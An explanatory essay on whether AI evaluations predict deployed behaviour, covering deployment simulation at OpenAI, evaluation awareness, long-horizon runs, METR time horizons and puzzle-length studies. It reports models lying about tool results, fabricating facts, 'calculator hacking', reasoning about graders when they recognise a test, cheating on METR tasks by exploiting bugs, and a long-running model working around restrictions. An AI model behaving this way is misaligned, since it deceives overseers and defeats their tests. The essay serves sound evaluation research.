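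The models are also small. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Luo and colleagues measured 49.8% for talkie and 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of talkie's parameters. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, in summer 2026, but their page still described it as a plan in mid-September. The other documented English models that Liu listed in October are all smaller than talkie.

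Training a model built on old text to answer questions introduces modern influence. Levine and colleagues began this training for talkie with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to polish them. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited the example answers to words from an old source passage plus a short list of function words, but modern models still wrote some of the questions and filtered the examples. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the smallest set of examples followed instructions significantly worse than talkie.

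Without this training, talkie recalled only 2.9% of earlier events on the strict score, compared with 34.5% with it. Most of that knowledge was presumably already in the model, so a tester who examined only the version without this training would have reported that the knowledge was missing when the problem was retrieving it.

### Present-day models in the past

The experiment can also be reversed by testing large models on nineteenth-century prose. Such prose is a small part of every large model's training data, so the test shows how well broad data prepare a model for conditions that are rare rather than absent.

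Luo and colleagues selected HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing and had Claude rewrite them in older prose.

| Model | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

On the rewritten questions, the modern models lost 7 to 12 points of accuracy, while the old-text models held steady or gained. If the rewriting had simply made the questions harder, every model should have lost accuracy. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the rewritten set contains fewer than half of the questions. Still, part of what looks like weak reasoning in an old-text model is evidently a mismatch of style, and modern models have the same trouble with the rewritten style. Both modern models tested are small,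 and larger ones may cope better.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A model might have to fill in a missing sentence, or write what an Indian historian in 1922 would have said about the British politician Macaulay. To check for memorisation, the researchers asked four modern models to restore obscure names in passages from the same books, and the models got none right in 240 tries.

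The benchmark has two scoring methods that produce opposite rankings. The first compares the probability a model gives to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gives to false or anachronistic ones. Talkie ranked first by this method, picking the authentic answer in 39.5% of the fill-in questions, against 18.2% for its modern twin and 10.8% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. The twin comparison is the cleanest evidence in this area that the period of the training text matters, since the modern twin scores higher than talkie on general knowledge tests.

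The second method lets the models write freely, and a Claude model compares what they write with authentic and false answers.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing new passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

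The commercial models win easily and have improved fast, but on new passages they still fall some way short of the 90 that authentic text averages on the scale. Underwood and colleagues describe the remaining fault as caricature, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women. Yet the reasoning models can often recognise a style that they can't produce. When they had to choose between their own poor answers and the authentic ones, they chose correctly 71% to 84% of the time.

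This only partly supports the argument from data coverage. These models' training data already included material on the past, but GPT-4o used it poorly and GPT-5.6 uses it much better. A model can handle a condition badly even within the tested range, until its developers improve something else. Underwood and colleagues think the improvement may be a side effect of better reasoning. Training GPT-4.1 further on period text raised its score for authentic style from 11.9 to 88.4, on a separate scale, but cut its score for filling gaps from 65.6 to 38.9.

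### From a 1930 model to a 2026 model

So far, talkie's failures are very weak evidence about the limits of a 2026 model. Talkie is much smaller, and its training text is full of misprints. The Python test is also harder for talkie than a new programming language would be for a current model, which was trained on code in many languages and could draw on all of them. An equivalent test for a current model would need an idea as foreign to today's web as software was to the newspapers of 1930, and nobody can write that test yet. Like any hindcast, the Python test evaluates only the training method.

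The trend across model sizes might carry over to current models. If models trained on old text are bad at learning unfamiliar things, and larger ones are just as bad, the training method is probably the cause, and current models may share the weakness. If the weakness shrinks steadily with size, a failure at 13 billion parameters is no reason to expect one in a much larger model. Levine and colleagues' Python results are weak evidence of steady improvement with size, but the scores are too low to extrapolate with any confidence.

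A better experiment would use a cutoff of 1900, because text up to 1930 is free of copyright in the United States and researchers could use the next thirty years for both training and testing. At each of several sizes they would train two models on the same amount of text from the same kinds of source, with the same transcription errors. One would stop at 1900, and the other would include text up to 1930. Both would then work through problems in a field that barely existed in 1900, such as radio engineering with vacuum tubes, with an explanatory chapter in the prompt. The textbooks that supplied the problems would stay out of both training sets. The quantity to watch is

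deficit = score of the 1930 model − score of the 1900 model.

Because both models get the same explanation, the deficit would mostly measure how much a model needs earlier exposure to a subject to learn more about it. Suppose the deficit is 30 points at 1 billion parameters, 20 at 10 billion and 10 at 100 billion. Then the old models' limit would probably not apply to the largest current models. If the deficits were instead 30, 29 and 29, there would be good reason to worry that it does. Researchers should train each pair with several random seeds, and repeat the whole series with a cutoff of 1880 to check that the result isn't peculiar to radio.

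That still leaves a gap of a century to modern text. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Running the same comparison on those models would show whether the trend holds for modern text. Researchers could then predict the deficit for a current model, publish the figure, and wait two years. They would then train a copy of the model further on text from those two years and compare it with the original on subjects that first appeared in that period.

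## Whether recent conversations predict how the next model behaves

A company about to release a chat model can't wait two years to check a forecast, but it has millions of recent conversations with people who will probably use the new model too. If next month's users ask roughly what last month's users asked, the company can estimate how often the new model will misbehave by giving it last month's messages and counting how often it does.

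Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
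3. Run an automated search through the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count the cases, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

If X is the new model and Y the old one, the forecast for a behaviour c is r_c(X → Y), the share of X's answers to Y's users that show c. It predicts r_c(X), the rate of c once X has its own users.

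For the waterworks, this would mean running last year's demand through a new plant. The test would expose any new fault that appears at those levels of demand, but would miss faults that appear only at levels that weren't reached last year.

OpenAI tested its own models on a filtered part of its own traffic and used one of its models as the grader. It used conversations with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data. It left out its own staff, business customers on the Enterprise plan, programmers who build the models into their own products, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. This left about 1.3 million conversations with four models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. The results therefore apply to ordinary chat, but the filter may remove some of the ordinary chats that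 matter most, because people with something to hide are probably more likely to use a temporary chat.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The main test was GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved its software and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results for earlier models are retrospective.

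Someone deciding whether to release a model will want to know which behaviours will become more common. In 13 cases of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave ("challenging prompts"), did so in 7 (54%).

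Half of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. The real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. These rates rest on few examples, but a test that every model passes could not have detected any change in them. Without extremism, simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 out of 10 cases right against 7 out of 10 for the usual test. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind test of GPT-5.4.

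Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold difference counts equally. This is limited evidence for the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Anyone who knows that models often hide their uncertainty and rarely produce extremist content can get a high correlation without simulating anything. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

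The researchers had registered a stricter comparison with those old rates. If graders find K cases in N answers and the forecast rate was p, the penalty is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N.

This is a proper score, and lower is better. Simulation scored lower than assuming last time's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly higher, and the test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

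The table shows some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

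Simulation did best at forecasting lying about tools, in which a model invents or misstates what a tool such as web search returned. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. No analysis of GPT-5.2's behaviour alone could have predicted that increase. But the forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the real rate, and the old rate would have been a much better guess. These two results almost cancel out in the overall score, and most of simulation's remaining disadvantage comes from calculator hacking.

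Williams and colleagues also report that simulation beat the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This split is a new case of the forecaster's dilemma, since nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change. It does show that simulation can detect large changes, which the old rate never can. But where little changed, a company that relied on simulation alone would have had worse forecasts than the old rate gave.

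### An unfaithful copy of ChatGPT

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers was 21 times too low. It was also well below GPT-5.2's actual rate, so anyone comparing the two would have expected the rate to fall, but it tripled.

A forecast can go wrong because users have changed what they ask, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had users and then ran the simulation again on GPT-5.4's own conversations. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

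r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket compares old and new conversations, using the same model and software. The second compares the simulation with the real product, using conversations from the same source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behaviour has a real rate of 40, and a simulated rate of 10 on the new conversations and 8 on the old ones. The simulation makes the forecast too low by a factor of 4, and the old conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. If the old conversations had given 20, the two errors would have partly cancelled.

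For GPT-5.4, the unfaithful simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search today doesn't return what it returned in January. A model that misuses its browser will do so at the normal rate only if the browser works normally.

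The change in conversations also did little harm because it was small. The old conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the new ones from 12 to 26 March, and both came from the same product. The finding that the environment matters more than the conversations therefore holds for a gap of a few months, but it can't be used to predict what happens when people start using a model for something new.

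OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model in July, suggests that the copy has improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the rates of disallowed content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. The company also changed the way it makes forecasts. It now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one,

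predicted change = r(new → old) / r(old → old),

so that any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out, much as the recorded pressure cancelled out in the cyclone experiment. A distortion that affects only one of the models would remain. The improvements also had a cost, because OpenAI had changed its software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the outcomes.

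In coding work, a model may read files, run programs and send requests, and the researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. They instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model, acting as judge, saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. The researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge over eight rounds, so a more capable judge might still notice the difference.

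The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one positive test. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective search of simulated answers would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new. The researchers assumed that it would reliably find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times, so the result applies to behaviours with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The rule of three would give a much lower figure, but it assumes that the search recognises every case.

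### Tests that look like tests

A test that covers the right subjects can still differ from real use because it may contain clues that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers worry about it because it may lead the model to behave better than it otherwise would.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They had the model answer real messages, replayed messages and questions from ordinary evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other copies checked the model's reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer.

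| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |

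The clues that a conversation was a test were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. The judge identified nearly all the AIME transcripts as tests, but the model seldom reasoned about grading in them, and the answer to a mathematics problem is the same whether or not it is in an exam. The risk is greater in tests of honesty and obedience, where the right answer may depend on who is watching. The monitors rated how far metagaming had influenced the model's decisions from 0 to 100, and the average was 51 in the tests for scheming, 73 in the tests for cheating and 0.08 in real use. The figures for scheming depend heavily on one test about sabotaging a safety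 evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a metagaming rate of 96%. In 12 of the other 14 scheming tests, the rate was below 20%.

A small calculation shows how large the effect on a score could be. Suppose a model misreports its work in 2% of tasks that look ordinary and in 0.1% of tasks that look like tests. If it recognises 99% of test tasks as tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for them, its rates are

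in testing: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%.

The model misreports 16 times as often in use as in testing, even if the tasks cover the same subjects in the same proportions. The tasks differ in appearance, and because nearly every test task looks like a test, the fault has almost no effect on the score. Adding more test tasks would only measure the 0.12% misreporting rate more precisely. Weather models such as FourCastNet don't have this problem because they can't behave differently when someone is scoring their forecasts.

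These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI publication Transformer reported that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this weakened its own tests of Astra.

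Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, as the first two rows of the table show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a clean result on an obvious test. But the close match between simulated and real conversations in the table comes from GPT-5.2, and a stronger model may notice details that GPT-5.2 missed, particularly in the simulated tools. A week after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

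### Which conversations to replay

A company that wants to predict next month has to decide how far back to sample. Williams and colleagues used long windows, covering most of each model's time in use, and later suspected that this was a mistake. For the typical behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though for the behaviours that varied most, the change of model mattered more. That favours using only the latest conversations. However, OpenAI also adjusted the product during those weeks, for example by editing the instructions that begin every conversation, so users may not have caused all of the variation. A short window can also miss seasonal changes in use. For example, a sample from July will contain little homework, so it will predict September poorly.

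The oldest conversations in the study come from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehavior rates they predicted from these answers were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

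The two sources differ in more than age. WildChat's users knew that strangers might read their messages, and their conversations were short. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The predictions were worst for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, where use has changed most. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. To isolate the effect of age, OpenAI would have to compare samples of its own traffic from different years, filtered in the same way.

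Even so, the old chats exposed a fault that nobody could have seen when people wrote them, because they already contained messages that provoke it. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat conversations led GPT-5.1 into calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

The gap between 2.44 and 1.75 shows that old conversations predict ordinary use less well. It doesn't show whether they can expose limits that recent conversations miss, and data that does expose such limits can even have a higher average error. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations about a bank run. Nobody asked about one last month, but 500 people did in an older sample of 100,000 conversations, from a month with a banking crisis. The recent sample shows no failures, while the old one shows about 50. If next month is quiet, the recent sample's predicted failure rate of zero will be more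 accurate than the old sample's 0.05%, even though the company could have found the problem before the next crisis only by using the old sample.

Williams and colleagues drew the WildChat conversations at random and scored them on how well they matched current rates, so their study doesn't test this second use. To test it, researchers could pick old conversations from unusual weeks, such as the start of a war or a product recall, and look for failures that are missing from a recent sample of the same size. They would still need to check that each failure isn't just caused by the conversation's age. For example, a grader may mark a model wrong for giving today's date or today's law in reply to a message from 2023, although that answer would be right in actual use.

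### New abilities and other products

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for new models with later outcomes only in ChatGPT, and only for a series of similar models. For the coding tool Codex, they showed that simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, which tests the simulation but not a forecast for a new model. They write that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model is able to do. If the next version of ChatGPT could make payments from a user's bank account, no old conversation would contain a request to pay a bill, so we could not learn how often it pays the wrong person by replaying old conversations. Oversampling risky conversations wouldn't help, because none would involve such payments. This is the same as the waterworks problem, except that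 the new model itself creates the new demand, as people learn what it can do and begin to ask for it.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a broader objection, which applies even when a model's abilities stay the same. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the software around it (such as its instructions, memory and tools) and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises the system. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Their example is a model that advises doctors on drug interactions. One hospital passes each question straight to the model. Another adds software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything.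 The two systems contain the same model, so any test of the model alone gives both the same score, but one of them will miss an allergy that the other asks about.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment on three models, with four sets of instructions and 180 transcripts. Telling the model to help users check its answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. The exact scores are uncertain because each combination of model and instructions had only about 15 transcripts, but the difference between the two models is large. The effect of the instructions on one would have been a poor predictor of their effect on the other.

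Using real conversations does not by itself answer the objection. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. One of them, WildBench, draws on more than a million real chats, but it grades single answers against a checklist, so it can't measure how a model and a user sort out a misunderstanding. Deployment simulation also grades one answer at a time. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but those estimates were rates of misbehaviour in single answers.

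The objection proves that two systems built on the same model can behave differently, but not that they usually differ by much. A company that gave up on prediction because of it would lose useful evidence. Deployment simulation largely meets the condition in the formula, because it keeps the software close to the real product and samples the real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its median error at a factor of 1.5, but that figure is for ChatGPT's software and users. A hospital that builds the same model into its own system would need to replay its own conversations, which it won't have if it has never used such a system.

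## Whether short tests predict long runs and rare failures

Deployment simulation grades one answer at a time. Some models now work on a task for days, and a popular chat model answers far more questions than a company could replay before a release. Testers therefore extrapolate from short tasks to long ones, from easy problems to hard ones, or from thousands of uses to billions. Even a test with the right kinds of task can miss a limit that appears only beyond the range it covers.

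### What changes in a long run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes ignored its instructions and worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, changed the model's training and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

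A long run gives a model more attempts. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of ending in an unwanted action, there is a 63% chance of at least one such action in 200 attempts. A test that allows time for only one attempt would give the persistent model the same score as a model that stops at the first obstacle.

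Models can also lose track of instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Forgetting makes the risk grow with time. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action every hour, while another's hourly risk starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every ten hours. Ten-hour tests could not distinguish them, however many were run, because both have the same total risk of about 1% over the first ten hours. Over 100 hours, the first model's risk is about 10% and the second's about 42%.

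Finally, steps that are acceptable on their own can add up to something that nobody would have approved. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 at a time without asking. It could make forty purchases of $49 without breaking this rule and spend $1,960 in total. An evaluation that grades each action separately would pass all forty purchases.

OpenAI's account shows that short tests can miss such failures, but not how often, because it gives no failure rates. When the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But those situations came from the same period of use that had prompted the changes, so they are a weak test of how the safeguards handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI had also seen no serious case in the several weeks since it restored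 access, which is better evidence, although only a limited group was using the model.

### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently it completes each one. METR then fits a curve to the results, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

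P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls each time t doubles. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 88% of half-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can run.

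If a model fails most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies inside the tested range. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate is imprecise, but METR had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it.

Stronger models now have time horizons near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Few of the tasks take a person more than 16 hours, and METR considers estimates of longer horizons unreliable. For example, suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only other tasks are ten that take 16 hours. A single success or failure among those ten would change its measured success rate on 16-hour tasks by 10 percentage points.

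| 16-hour tasks completed | Fitted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 30 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91 hours |
| 8 of 10 | About 1,800 hours |

The model succeeds more than half the time at every task length in the test, so its horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, comes entirely from extending the curve. One more success triples the horizon, and the next one multiplies it by 20.

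This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because testers couldn't settle on what to count as a success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
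| Counted as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after excluding the cheating attempts. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

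The first figure is the relevant one for an employer who wants the work done within the rules. The third may be closer to what the model can achieve when nobody enforces the rules, but it also includes successes that relied on faults in the test, which a real project may not have. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

On the usual count, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That was reasonable, but it means the time horizon contributed little to METR's judgement in the case where it mattered most.

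### The puzzle dispute

METR's longer tasks also tend to be harder, so its results don't separate the effects of length and difficulty. Puzzles come closer to separating them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player moves one disk at a time and can't place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length while the rules stay the same.

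Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond some size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less before answering, although they had room to reason more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

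Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. In another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across, while a boat for four is enough for any number. The models therefore scored zero on versions of the puzzle that have no solution.

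Lawsen also pointed to output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a full answer for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some models stopped early, writing that they were doing so to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

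In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. Output limits can't explain the remaining failures. The collapse at seven or eight disks came long before the models ran out of output space, as Lawsen accepts. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Most models also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

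The program test shows that the models knew the method, while the original test required them to carry out each step themselves. A program is enough for someone who only needs the moves, but the program test gives little evidence about whether a model can perform hundreds of dependent steps without a mistake.

### A steady error can look like a cliff

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, however long the puzzle is. Its chance of a perfect solution is

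p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time, but the eight-disk version, which takes 255 moves, only about 8% of the time. A tester could have predicted this drop from the error rate per move on five disks, so a collapse on longer puzzles is not enough to show a limit that was absent from shorter ones.

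This arithmetic weakens the argument of a newer paper. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. They had assumed that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt decline would indicate pattern matching, but a constant error rate also produces an abrupt decline. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gently falling curve has such a point.

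For the Tower of Hanoi, errors do seem to be spread fairly evenly, so engineers can reduce them by repeating each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, describes a system that gives each move to a separate model call and takes votes on the answer. It solved the 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Good performance on single steps, combined with error correction, carried over to a run far longer than a single call could complete.

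In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the same approach fails on another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave the models the solution method and tested them on every position separately. The models made almost no errors on most steps. But o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each colour, as did GPT-5.2 with 15.

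Voting can't fix such steps. Suppose two answers compete, and voting continues until one leads by three votes. If each vote has a 92% chance of going to the right answer, that answer loses less than 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it loses 77% of the time, and requiring a bigger lead makes it lose more often. One such step is enough to ruin most runs, however good the model is at the others.

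The errors came from copying long rows of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Small boards have no long rows, so these errors don't arise there, and multiplying the success rates from small boards would predict far too much success on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they haven't tested it.

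They did get past the hard steps using a different method. Their system has the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagree, and it combines plans that start from neighbouring positions.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Puzzles solved with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 80% |

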